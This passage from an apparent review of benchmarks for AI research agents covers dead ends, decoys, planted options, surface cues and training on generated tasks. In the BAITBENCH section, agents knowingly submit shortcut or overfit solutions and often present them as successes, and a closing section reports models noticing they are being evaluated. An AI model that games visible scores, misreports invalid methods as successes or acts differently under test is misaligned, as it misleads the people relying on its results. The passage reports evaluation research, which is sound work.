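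Other versions of the experiment, all with Qwen3.8-Flash, help explain the losses. The agent spent less effort on decoys that looked less suspicious or were easier to rule out, and these decoys did less damage. It spent more tokens on harmless code in the same places than on either kind of weakened decoy, yet the harmless code reduced findings the least. The share of tokens spent on planted material is therefore an imperfect measure of harm. Reading irrelevant code seems to reduce findings less than trying to prove that it matters. The losses also grew with the number of decoys, fastest between three and five.

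### Shortcuts that raise the visible score

Decoys in a codebase never reward an agent, but the shortcuts in *BAITBENCH*, by Prasad and colleagues, improve the score the agent sees during the project. They have no value on a hidden test set, so they are dead ends by the definition used here.

The suite contains the coin-flip task described earlier and two tasks in which the agent predicts a number from 50 features. In one of the prediction tasks, every row of the public test set has four near-duplicates in the training data with exactly the same target, so an agent can make almost no error by copying the target of the closest training row. Without copying, a model's error can't go below about 0.8, because part of each target is random. The hidden test has no duplicates, so copying doesn't help there. In the other prediction task, rows from the same source, such as one user or device, appear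 in both the training data and the public test. The agent can look up the usual target for that source, but the hidden test contains only new sources.

Prasad and colleagues ran each of seven agents about 180 times, with ten runs for each of 18 combinations of task, dataset size and instructions. Two language models then judged whether each submitted solution relied on a shortcut or on overfitting to the public test. On average, they judged that 57.1% did. The rate was 82.5% for shared sources, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's low rate isn't evidence of restraint, because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Its rate was 46.8% in the runs that did.

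The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third model from an unrelated family gave an overall figure of 59.5%. The two judges agreed much less on the coin-flip task, where one found overfitting in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. People checked a small set of deliberately difficult cases and agreed with each judge about three-quarters of the time.

Across the three tasks, agents took the shortcut less often when they had more data. The rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000, although it didn't fall for shared sources. In the smallest near-duplicate task, the 80 training rows are copies of only 20 distinct cases, too few to estimate the weights of 50 features well. An agent that refused the shortcut there had little else to submit, so how tempting a dead end is depends partly on the alternatives.

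An unclear goal explains only a small part of the behaviour. The instructions set the lowest error on the public test as the goal and forbade using the test labels directly but not the planted shortcuts, so the agents could be said to have done their job. In half of the runs, Prasad and colleagues added a rule that a gain from duplicates, overlapping sources or similar features of the benchmark didn't count as a success. The rate fell by only 6.2 points, to 54.0%, and most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate dropped by 24.4 points.

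Many agents knew they were taking a shortcut or overfitting. Both judges found one of these problems in 681 runs, and in 59.3% of those runs the agent had named the shortcut or questioned its method's validity. More often than not, it presented the shortcut as a success. In 16.6% of the 681 runs, the agent openly questioned the method and submitted the solution anyway.

The added rule changed what agents wrote more than what they submitted. Prasad and colleagues compared 238 pairs of runs in which an agent used a shortcut both with and without the rule. The agent described the method as invalid in 9.7% of the runs without the rule and 26.5% of those with it. They also had four agents label every experiment as valid, invalid or unsure, and told them never to keep an invalid one. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, 56.3% ended in a shortcut, compared with 55.6% without the labels.

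This is the strongest evidence in these studies that an agent's stated verdict on a direction does not reliably predict whether the agent will drop that direction. But the evidence concerns shortcuts that raise the visible score. An agent might act on its verdict more readily if continuing brought it no benefit.

The coin-flip task has random labels, so there is nothing to learn, but its instructions keep it from being a pure test of whether agents give up. They tell the agent never to stop and to think harder if it runs out of ideas. An agent that correctly concludes the labels are random must still keep running experiments until time runs out, and it can give up only by reporting in its final summary that it found no signal.

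### Persistence, recognition, distraction and temptation

| Task | How the agent meets the dead end | What the score records | Tendency measured | Other possible cause of a poor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional search worlds | It inherits up to ten failed searches | Whether any later search reaches the productive route | Persistence | The instruction to continue from there |
| AARRI-Bench | It reads the logs of five failed runs | Whether its report recommends stopping | Recognition | Wording that the grader doesn't accept |
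| Codebases with decoys | It comes across decoys among real leads | Effort spent on decoys and real findings lost | Distraction | No affordable way to rule a decoy out |
| *BAITBENCH* | It finds a shortcut that improves the visible score | Whether the submitted solution relies on it | Temptation | The instruction to improve that score |

Performance on one of these tasks may not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the only model that appears in three of the studies. It left the dead chain in 92.5% of the search worlds after ten failed steps, but its solutions relied on a shortcut or on overfitting in 69.4% of *BAITBENCH* runs. On the AARRI-Bench category that includes the dead-end task, it passed 53.8% or 61.5% of tasks, depending on the software it ran in. Qwen3-Next also passed 53.8% of that category but left the dead chain in only 23.5% of worlds. These results don't suggest that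 models that recognize a dead end on paper also tend to leave one, but the evidence is weak because the category covers much more than dead ends and the two models ran in different software.

The remedies are likely to differ too. An agent that persists because failed searches fill its context might do better with a short summary of what it has ruled out. An agent that can't tell a decoy from a real lead needs an easier way to check or a time limit on each suspicion, and a summary wouldn't help it. For an agent that knowingly submits a shortcut, the designer would have to change the reward, since neither a warning nor a request to label its own experiments made much difference.

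## Do agents find the planted high-value direction?

The strongest agents find a hidden best option or true mechanism more often than random choice would. Many other models do little or no better than chance, and a simple systematic plan can match or beat a strong agent. The evidence comes from four experiments in which the designers knew the answer and the agent chose what to test. Three use simulations, one each of causal networks, invented laws of physics and chemical reactions. The fourth replays measurements from a real chemistry experiment.

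### Finding the direct causes of an outcome

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, the agent has to work out which variables in a hidden network directly affect an outcome *Y*, and how strongly. The variables have meaningless names. The agent has one budget for both observing the system as it is and running experiments. In an experiment, it sets chosen variables to one set of values in half of the sample and to another set in the other half. Each experimental sample uses more of the budget than an observational one.

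Changing one variable and watching *Y* doesn't show whether that variable is a direct cause. Suppose a one-unit rise in *A* raises *B* by 2 units, each unit of *B* raises *Y* by 1.5, and *A* affects *Y* in no other way. An agent that raises only *A* by one unit will see *Y* rise by 3 and may conclude that *A* is a direct cause. In a controlled experiment, the agent changes *A* while holding the other variables fixed, including *B*, and *Y* stays the same.

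The designers based the budget on what a competent statistician would need. Their reference procedure screens the variables with observations that use little of the budget, runs one controlled experiment on each, and applies a standard significance test. With the default budget, it identified exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials. With a fifth of that budget, it did so in 60.

Agents varied widely in how often they succeeded. When six models worked on the same fifteen networks, Gemini 3.8 Flash found exactly the right causes in 93% of cases, while the two weakest models did so in 13% and 33%. Two of the six ran about ten controlled experiments per network, and the other four ran at most one. Even the low scores overstate what the two weakest models established by experiment. Their experiments settled the status of only 2% and 5% of the candidate variables, so they must have guessed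 the rest or inferred it from observations.

### Poor allocation or too little data?

In one study, a budget 125 times as large raised the share of networks for which an agent identified exactly the right causes from 17% to 78%. Its remaining mistakes suggest that it was limited more by how it tested variables than by a lack of data. With the smallest budget, 90% of its errors concerned variables it had never tested. With the largest, none did, and 81% concerned variables it had tested without holding the others fixed, although only 16 errors were left to classify. The agent ran no controlled experiments below the largest budget, and at that budget it ran one in only 15% of attempts.

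The meaning of the 17% depends on the starting budget, and the paper doesn't make clear whether this was the default or a fifth of it. If it was the default, the reference procedure would almost always have succeeded, so nearly all of the failures were due to how the agent used its budget. If it was a fifth, the reference procedure would have succeeded only about 20% of the time, so the failures were mostly due to a lack of data. In either case, the largest budget was at least 25 times the default, so a lack of data can't explain why the agent still got 22% of the networks wrong.

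Two further tests separate the explanations more directly. In one, the designers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a ready-made set of data on every candidate variable. It found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 networks with data from controlled experiments, and in 9 of 15 with the same amount of data from uncontrolled experiments. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the model can usually interpret good evidence when someone else has collected it. In the other, the model had to estimate the effects in a network it had already been shown, and it ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts.

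The other test limited how many samples the agent could buy at once. The agent's success rate rose from 21% to 64%, and the share of attempts with at least one controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%. The best limit was seven samples, close to the 6.6 that an adequately sized experiment needed, so the limit in effect set the sample size for the agent. Since the budget stayed the same, much of the agent's earlier failure must have come from allocating it poorly.

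The designers attribute 94.5% of all errors to how agents gathered evidence and the rest to how they interpreted it. That split is probably too sharp, because the scoring assigns each error to the earliest step at which the agent failed and counts a variable as untested if the agent studied it only through observations. Poor analysis also played a part. With a few basic statistical tools, the agent did better on the smallest budget than it had on the largest without them, because it could learn more from observations, which use little of the budget.

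Instructions also helped three models that had never run controlled experiments. Given a written five-step procedure, they ran between 2.7 and 4.5 such experiments per network and found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. Three other models ran controlled experiments without being told to. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time, but the other two succeeded in only 60% and 53% of cases, less often than two of the instructed models. Controlled experiments are therefore necessary for reliable answers here, but an agent that runs them can still choose the wrong variables or sample sizes.

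### Chosen experiments against random ones

A reference procedure shows how well a good plan could do, but not how much an agent benefits from making its own choices. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured this by taking those choices away. They built 22 simulated worlds, each with its own hidden law of motion. In one, the force between particles keeps reversing direction, and in another, invisible particles pull on the visible ones.

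The agent has up to 16 rounds of experiments. In each round it releases test particles, choosing their starting positions, speeds and charges, and when to measure them. At the end it submits an explanation of the law and a program that predicts how particles move. It passes if the program's error is below 10% of the natural variation in particle positions and a language model scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1. In the comparison condition, a program picks the particles' starting conditions at random, and the same agent analyses the results.

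Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better with their own experiments than with random ones. Opus 4.7 kept improving with more rounds. GPT-5.5 explained the worlds better with two, four or eight rounds, but its pass rate hardly rose after four. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 settles on a law early and then adjusts the numbers in it. They plot the advantage over random experiments but don't state its size, so it is hard to tell how much choosing experiments well helped. Both models still failed most of the time. Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of worlds on a single attempt, and half of them at least once in five attempts.

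Open-weight models did about equally well with chosen and random experiments. Wiemann and colleagues take this as a sign that these models don't make good use of their experiments. But a model that can't work out a law from the measurements will fail however good the experiments are, and the best open-weight models passed only two of the 22 worlds in five attempts. The comparison therefore measures the value of choosing experiments only for agents that can use good data. Giving a strong model the experiments that a weak one chose would show more clearly whether the weak model chose badly.

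Two attempts by Opus 4.7 at the world with the reversing force show how much the choice of measurement period can matter. Both began with a broad first round. In one, the model noticed that the particles' speeds went up and down, measured them over much longer periods and found the law within four rounds. In the other, it guessed from the early motion that the force was constant over time, then measured over shorter and shorter periods, which were too short to show the reversal. Every result agreed with its guess, and it submitted the wrong law after five of its 16 rounds.

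Better experiments don't help an agent that never considers the right explanation. In the world with invisible particles, neither model proposed in any attempt that they existed. Opus 4.7 once measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could account for, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. Wiemann and colleagues had Opus 4.7 identify the main cause of each of 50 failed attempts, 30 of its own and 20 by GPT-5.5. The main cause was experiments that couldn't separate rival explanations in 8 of Opus 4.7's failures and 1 of GPT-5.5's, and failure to consider the right kind of law in 6 of Opus 4.7's and 9 of GPT-5.5's. These counts are rough, because each failure was assigned only one main cause and Opus 4.7 was judging its own work as well as a rival's.

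### Which reasoning steps separate strong agents from weak ones

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) gives the agent every possible explanation, so the agent doesn't have to think of any itself. A catalyst turns a starting material into a product by one of 20 listed mechanisms, and the agent has five experiments to find out which one. For each experiment, it chooses only the initial amounts of starting material, catalyst and product. A program then simulates the reaction with measurement noise, fits all 20 mechanisms to the data so far and shows the agent how well each one fits.

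The score is the share of 200 simulated reactions in which the true mechanism fits best after the fifth experiment. The program does the fitting, and the agent's own verdict doesn't count, so the score depends only on which experiments the agent chose.

| Source of the experiments | True mechanism fits best |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.0% |
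| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.0% |
| Evenly spread experiments, fixed in advance | 46.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 43.5% |
| Bayesian optimization | 42.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% |

The evenly spread experiments are a tougher comparison than random ones, because a program picks five points as far apart as possible. Bayesian optimization uses past results to predict which conditions will leave the least uncertainty, but it has no information about the mechanisms and only three experiments left after its two starting points. With 200 reactions, the standard error of a difference between two rows is about 5 percentage points, so only the two Gemini models are clearly ahead of the evenly spread experiments. A third method simulates the mechanisms to estimate the expected information gain of 100 possible conditions and picks the one with the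 highest. It outscored every agent, so even the best agent had room to improve.

To find out where weaker agents go wrong, Kuroki and colleagues had two language models score the agents' written reasoning on four steps: updating the list of plausible mechanisms, explaining how those mechanisms differ, designing an experiment that would expose the difference, and predicting what each mechanism would produce. Almost all of the ten models tested updated the list well, and most could explain the differences. The models varied much more in designing experiments and making predictions. Scores for experiment design had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the final score, and scores for prediction had one of 0.74.

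For one reaction, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 had narrowed the options to the same four mechanisms. One needs a second molecule of starting material to bind to the catalyst, and two others need the catalyst to be activated first. Gemini proposed using very little starting material, which should stall the reaction under the first mechanism but not under the other two. Mistral proposed adding some product to see whether the reaction would "reset", which had little to do with how its two leading mechanisms differed.

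These correlations don't show that better reasoning on paper leads to better experiments. The judges saw the agent's argument but not how informative its experiment turned out to be. Two chemists who checked a sample of the scores agreed well with the judges on prediction, but only one clearly agreed with them on experiment design. When Kuroki and colleagues told nine models to go through all four steps explicitly, every model's average prediction score rose. The share of mechanisms identified changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. The procedure in *Causal Discovery Bench* may have worked better because it specified which comparison to make, while these instructions left that choice to the agents.

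Another test makes it less certain that the best agents succeed by reasoning about the mechanisms. Kuroki and colleagues hid the descriptions of the 20 mechanisms and gave the agent only their numbers and how well each one fitted. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 57.5% to 44.0%, below the score for evenly spread experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.5%, almost the same as before, so it can apparently choose good experiments using general knowledge of chemistry and the pattern of results.

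### Replaying a real chemistry experiment

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) uses a real plate of 28 small wells. Twenty-four held a reaction that can produce a dye, with six oxidants at four amounts each, and the other four were controls. The researchers had already measured every well, so a simulated instrument could return the stored results. The best well, E4, contained the largest amount of potassium permanganate. No other oxidant gave more than about 8% of E4's product signal, so the plate had a real high-value option rather than an invented one.

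The agent, running Claude Opus 5, could choose wells one at a time until it used up its budget of injections (one injection measures one well). It succeeded if it named E4 as the best. Liu and colleagues compared the agent with random selection, which includes the best well with probability *b*/28 for a budget of *b* injections.

| Budget (injections) | Searches that identified E4 | Chance that a random selection includes E4 |
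|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 4% |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% |
| 16 | 3 of 3 | 57% |
| 20 | 1 of 1 | 71% |
| 24 | 3 of 3 | 86% |
| 28 | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The agent typically measured E4 around its seventh injection, while a random order would reach it at injection 14.5 on average. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because with a budget of eight injections, three random searches would all include E4 only about 2% of the time. But all 23 searches used the same plate and the same model, so they are weak evidence of how the agent would do on a plate where the best well was harder to guess.

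Random order is also a weak baseline here, because the plate has an obvious structure. A chemist could test each oxidant once at the same moderate amount, then try the other three amounts of the best one. If permanganate stood out in the first six tests, this plan would reach E4 at the seventh, eighth or ninth injection, about as fast as the agent. Testing the largest amount of each oxidant first would reach it by the sixth. Liu and colleagues didn't test such plans and say that random selection isn't a fair baseline for them. The agent also knew which oxidant was in each well, so some of its lead over random order may come from knowing that permanganate is a strong oxidant.

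When the budget covered all 28 wells, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached E4 only at its 21st injection. This was a single search, so it may not be typical. Going in order wasn't a mistake, since the agent was going to measure every well anyway and its regret was zero. To measure speed under such a loose budget, a designer would have to reward speed in the instructions.

### From a list of options to a research project

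As in these tasks, finding a high-value direction in a real research project requires an agent to spend a limited budget on tests that mostly lead nowhere, and to use early results to decide what to try next. An agent that can't do this with 28 wells or 20 mechanisms is unlikely to do it in a large codebase. But success on these tasks is weaker evidence about real projects than failure is, because the designers have removed several of the difficulties.

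Three of the four tasks list the options, so the agent knows, for example, that one of the 20 mechanisms is true or that the best well is on the plate. An agent doing real research has no such list and must think of possibilities like "the data loader cuts off long examples" itself. *DiscoverPhysics* also gives no list, and both leading models often failed at it because they never considered the right kind of law.

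Carrying out a choice is also trivial, because the agent only names a well or enters a few numbers and a program does the rest. In a research project, an agent may know what to change and still fail to make it work, as in the speedrunning tasks. It therefore has to consider both how valuable a direction would be if it succeeded and whether it can carry it out.

Feedback is quick and fairly easy to interpret. One injection shows roughly what a well is worth, and every kinetic experiment returns a score for all 20 mechanisms. In a machine-learning project, by contrast, an agent might spend a day building something before it sees any result, and a poor result could mean either a bad idea or a bug. The agent then has to decide whether to continue, which it rarely has to do when each test takes one step.

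A designer could measure how much these differences matter by planting the same lever in several versions of one project. One version would list the lever among ten options and apply it whenever the agent asked. A second would list it but leave the coding to the agent, and a third wouldn't mention it. If agents pick the lever from the list but overlook it when it isn't listed, their main difficulty is thinking of it rather than judging its worth.

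## Do agents weigh the evidence or follow surface cues?

Agents do both, and the score on a single planted task usually can't show which one the agent did. In a controlled search experiment, nine of ten models gave a wrong answer more often when the misleading document came first in the results, even though the documents were the same. When models received all the evidence at once, the order hardly mattered. Training makes it harder to tell whether an agent is weighing the evidence, because an agent that practises on many tasks from one generator can learn how that generator builds them.

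### How a plant gives itself away

A surface cue is wording, position, naming or format that lets an agent tell which option the designer planted but isn't evidence of what that option is worth.

| Cue | Example | What an agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Only the high-value option has a precise, technical description | Pick it without running anything |
| Order | The designer always lists the high-value option last | Start at the end of the list |
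| Odd names | A folder name contains the word "trap" | Avoid everything in the folder |
| An obviously broken baseline | The learning rate is a thousand times too small | Repair it without diagnosing anything |
| A regular number of decoys | Every project contains exactly five | Trust whatever is left after finding five |
| A visible score that favours one option | One option gets the highest number on the public test | Choose the highest number |

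Some of these cues have occurred in real benchmarks. *CausalGame* had odd scenario names that leaked, and the security codebases described earlier all had five decoys in the main experiment.

Researchers learn something from a file called "old_loader" or a colleague's advice, so informative names and recommendations can be a legitimate part of a task. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) examines the influence of names with bandit problems, where an agent learns the payoffs of several options by trying them. The options' labels are unrelated to their payoffs, so any influence of the labels is a departure from choosing by results. The paper reports that the labels' associations bias how models explore, but notes that they could help in a task where they match the true payoffs. A cue therefore invalidates a test when it helps an agent in the test but wouldn't help in real research.

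A cue inside one task can help any agent that reads carefully. A pattern in how tasks are generated, such as always planting a data error, becomes visible only over many tasks, so it mainly helps agents that have trained on them. An agent may also recognize that the project is a test and change its behaviour, even if it doesn't know which option the designer planted. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. For example, random file names don't help if the high-value option is always a data error.

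### Telling the texts apart without the question

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* tested whether wording alone revealed a document's role in its fictional search worlds. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw pairs of texts from the same world, such as one from the productive route and one from the dead end, and had to say which text belonged to an unnamed class. It saw neither the question nor the names of the roles. Each set of worlds supplied 100 pairs and was accepted if accuracy fell between 0.40 and 0.60.

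Accuracy was 0.53 for the dead-end worlds and 0.59 for the worlds used to study result order, so both passed. It was 0.07 for a third set, used to study wrong initial guesses. Reversing the model's answers would give 0.93, so the model could tell the texts apart. The designers had given the two sides in this set different vocabularies so that they could classify the agents' searches automatically, and they exempted the set from the rule.

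The check can miss a moderate leak. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval around 0.59 runs from about 0.49 to 0.69, and a set on which the model's true accuracy was 0.65 would pass about one time in six. The model also had no labelled examples. A score near 0.5 means it didn't consistently lean towards one kind of text, but a model that had seen a few hundred examples might still find a difference. These documents are very short, whereas a research project has code, logs and dates that can also reveal what was planted.

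### Changing only the order

In the result-order experiment, each world has three documents that support the right answer and two that support a wrong one. In one world, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of search results always contains one document naming Ines Ashdown (correct), one naming Maren Morrow (wrong) and one on something else. The two versions differ only in whether the right or the wrong document comes first. The agent can make three calls to search or open documents.

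The table gives the increase in wrong answers when the wrong document came first, both when models had to search and when they received all five relevant documents in full. The last column covers runs in which the wrong document came first and the agent opened a document supporting the right answer.

| Model | Increase when searching (points) | Increase with all evidence supplied (points) | Searches ending without a choice | Still gave the wrong answer after opening a right document |
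|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% | 34% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% | 4% |

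All nine increases during search are statistically significant. For the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to tell even the direction of the effect.

A small increase doesn't necessarily mean that a model weighs evidence well. GLM-5 had the smallest increase, but it declined to choose in 89% of its searches. The models also failed in different ways. Opus 5 gave the wrong answer only when it hadn't opened a document that supported the right one. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened such a document, but still gave the wrong answer in two-thirds of the runs where it did.

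Following the order is sometimes reasonable. The first page shows one document on each side, and with only three calls an agent has little chance to discover that the right answer has more support. Real search engines also tend to put better sources first, so rank is a sensible way to break a tie. But in a planted project, an agent with this tendency will look gullible if the designer lists the decoy first and perceptive if the high-value option comes first. The comparison with the full-evidence version is harder to interpret, because that version also let agents read documents without using calls to open them and shuffled the remaining ones.

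### A wrong guess in the question

The same study tested prompts in which the user added a wrong guess to the question and asked the agent to check it. This cue resembles an optimistic note in a project's files. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed no detectable loss.

Luna's searches help explain the fall. When the question included the wrong guess, 79% of Luna's queries contained the suggested name, compared with 14% when it didn't. The search tool matches words, so it returned documents that supported the guess. Evidence against the guess turned up in only about 21% of runs, down from 76%. Luna may have favored the suggested answer or just copied the name into its queries.

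Telling agents to search for evidence against the leading answer raised accuracy by 30 points for Luna and 40 for Sol. The same instruction lowered MiniMax M2.5's accuracy by 10.5 points, even though the model opened more of the opposing evidence.

### A false source at the top of the results

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested a stronger version of this problem with 15,476 invented articles on 77 websites. It compared ordinary search results with results that had an extra article in first place, containing detailed false claims such as invented statistics and studies. The true articles remained available, and agents could use up to 100 rounds of searching and reading.

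With the false article, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5 hardly searched more when sources conflicted, making 6.61 tool calls per question with the article and 6.45 without it. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the article and 93% with it. The human sample was small and came from one of the four worlds, but these scores suggest that the questions were answerable. All six models in the study are now old, and newer ones may do better.

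These results are weaker evidence about position than the order experiment, because the false article was both new and ranked first. Shah and Ozgur did not test other ranks, and they treat the influence of position as a hypothesis.

Shah and Ozgur also removed several cues that would have made false articles easy to spot. Unreliable sites publish as often as reliable ones on average, so an agent can't just trust the sites with the most articles. The remaining cue is closer to real evidence, since several independent articles support a true claim and usually only one supports the planted claim. But the planted article is always the top result of the first search. An agent trained on this benchmark could learn to ignore the top result, which would raise its score without making it better at judging sources. Shah and Ozgur kept their human participants from using this rule by not telling them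 which condition they were in.

### When the visible score points to the wrong choice

*The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (Oikonomou and Raonic, 2026) studies a task where the option with the highest public score was often wrong. A fixed program checks whether an equation built from a list of candidate terms can explain simulated physical data. It reports that it has identified the equation, that the true equation can't be built from the list, or that the result is inconclusive. The agent only chooses which of twelve numerical summaries of the data the program will check. Each summary combines 7, 13 or 25 points in time with two to five waves, called test functions. The program multiplies the data by each wave and adds up the products over time.

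A definite verdict earns 10 points plus a margin. The margin for identifying an equation is at most 1. The margin for rejecting the list is

*r*/0.20 − 1, up to a maximum of 4

where *r* is the relative error of the best equation the program found. A rejection can therefore score almost 14, while an identification can't exceed 11, and a worse fit earns a rejection more points.

In one case the true equation was on the list. With 25 time points and two test functions, the program identified both of the equation's terms and the score was 10.87. With seven time points and five test functions, the error was 0.953, so the score was 10 + 0.953/0.20 − 1, or about 13.77, and the program wrongly rejected the list. Seven points are too few to follow the faster waves, and the resulting numerical error looked like a sign that the true equation was missing from the list.

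Oikonomou and Raonic then applied a simple rule, picking the highest score, to 1,800 cases. The rule rejected the list every time, which was wrong in the 1,500 cases where the true equation was on the list and right in the other 300. They also gave three Claude models the same kind of table, stating the goal in four ways. The counts below are wrong verdicts in 180 cases where the true equation was on the list.

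| Goal in the instructions | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Be decisive | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Maximize the score | 174 | 144 | 102 |
| Report missing physics | 179 | 180 | 180 |

The models could evidently find a reliable summary when asked to be accurate. When told to maximize the score, they largely followed that instruction, so we can't infer much from those errors about how well they judge evidence. In separate prompts, the models often called the summary with seven time points and five test functions the least trustworthy. When the goal was to report missing physics, they still chose it in at least 93% of the cases where they had called it the least trustworthy. Models in *BAITBENCH* also chose options they had recognized as bad.

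Position explains little of why the models chose that summary, which normally came fourth in the table. When Oikonomou and Raonic shuffled the rows and asked for the highest score, the models chose the same summary in 195 of 216 calls and the one now in fourth place in only 24. This agrees with the search experiment, where order mattered much less once all the evidence was visible. But order may have had some effect, since each case had only one shuffled order and wrong verdicts rose from 133 to 159 out of 180.

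A designer can reduce this problem by limiting how the agent chooses its evidence. When Oikonomou and Raonic required four summaries to agree, only 3 of the 1,800 verdicts were wrong, but 362 cases remained undecided. A fixed summary, which always used 25 time points and five test functions, gave 41 wrong verdicts and left 317 cases undecided. On a second benchmark, the fixed summary gave the correct verdict in all 900 cases, while the agreement rule left 255 undecided.

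### Learning the habits of a generator

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani et al., 2026) measures whether agents notice a pattern shared across a series of tasks. In one game, the agent must guess a number between 1 and 1,000 and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. Halving the range each time takes up to ten guesses. But the target in all ten rounds comes from the same three numbers, so an agent that notices this needs at most three guesses per round.

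Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash often began later rounds by halving the range again. Sometimes a model noticed a pattern but didn't use it. In a related game, Gemini 2.5 Flash observed that all previous targets had been between 1,461 and 2,278, then made 5,365 its first guess. Models that haven't trained on a generator's tasks may overlook even simple patterns in them, although none of these three is among the strongest models today.

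Mittal and colleagues changed this by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. They trained one version on single games and another on whole series. In number guessing, the original model earned a total reward of 2.23 over ten rounds, the version trained on single games earned 3.36, and the version trained on series earned 5.78. Most of the gain from 3.36 to 5.78 came from making better use of the regularity, and less came from gathering better evidence about it.

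The model trained on series also earned more reward when the regularities were new to it, on average 55% more than the original model and 26% more than the model trained on single games. On games it had never played, it earned an average of 14% more than the original model. Mittal and colleagues didn't include a model trained on single games in this comparison, so part of that 14% may reflect better play in general.

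*LatentGym* tests an agent's ability to find the regularity. In a research benchmark with planted options, the same skill could help an agent learn where the designer usually hides the best one. Better scores after training are therefore hard to interpret when the training and test tasks come from the same generator.

*TRACE*, the advertising simulator described earlier, shows this difficulty. Sun and colleagues first trained the open model Qwen3.5-35B on 1,200 successful investigations by Claude Opus 4.8, then used reinforcement learning on about 4,500 simulated cases. The model's share of fully correct diagnoses on test cases rose from 15.9% to 63.7% after the first stage and to 75.7% after the second. Claude Opus 5, without such training, reached 68.6%. The trained model also used about half as many tool calls as the original.

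But it became worse at recognizing cases with no injected cause. It was right on 76% of them after the first stage and 49% after the second, compared with 87% for Opus 5. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model to expect an injected cause. This had little effect on its overall score because only 20 of the test's 235 cases had none, so an agent that always named a cause could lose at most 8.5% of cases by doing so. Training can't fully explain such errors, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30% on the same cases without it.

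To keep *TRACE* solvable, Sun and colleagues include a case only if the effect of the injected cause is stronger than the strongest distraction. Agents could also learn from this filter to assume that the largest unexplained change is usually the answer, which is often false in real data.

### Do the gains carry over?

The test cases in *TRACE* use new campaigns but the same simulator and the same twelve answers. Sun and colleagues leave unseen causes and other domains to future work, so we can't tell from their results whether the gains reflect better diagnosis or familiarity with the simulator. Mittal and colleagues held out whole games, but these were all short text games, and they also leave more realistic settings to future work.

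Studies of agents that operate computers provide some evidence that training in synthetic environments transfers. In *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), agents that practised in generated apps completed 42.28% of tasks in real apps, 5.37 points more than the same model without this training, while agents trained in the real apps completed 40.94%. These percentages fit a set of 149 tasks, so the gain over the untrained model is eight tasks and the lead over real-app training is two. *Endless Terminals* (2026) trained models on 3,255 generated command-line tasks and reports improvements on TerminalBench 2.0, a human-made benchmark. *Fara-1.5* (2026) also reports gains on four real websites after training on imitations of them.

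These agents learned skills such as which button to press or which command to run, which work much the same outside the simulator. Prioritization depends more on how often attractive ideas fail and how large the best gains are, and a generator can get both wrong. An agent that has learned to expect one large hidden improvement per project may keep looking for it in a real project that has none.

### Recognizing the test

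As of autumn 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often agents recognize a planted research project as a test. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of tasks. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), models playing assigned characters answered a series of prompts in one conversation. They often noticed that they were being evaluated, and did so more as the conversation went on. The most outspoken was a character described as wary of exploitation. Each prompt ran only once per character, so these observations don't give reliable rates, but they still suggest starting each project in a fresh context.

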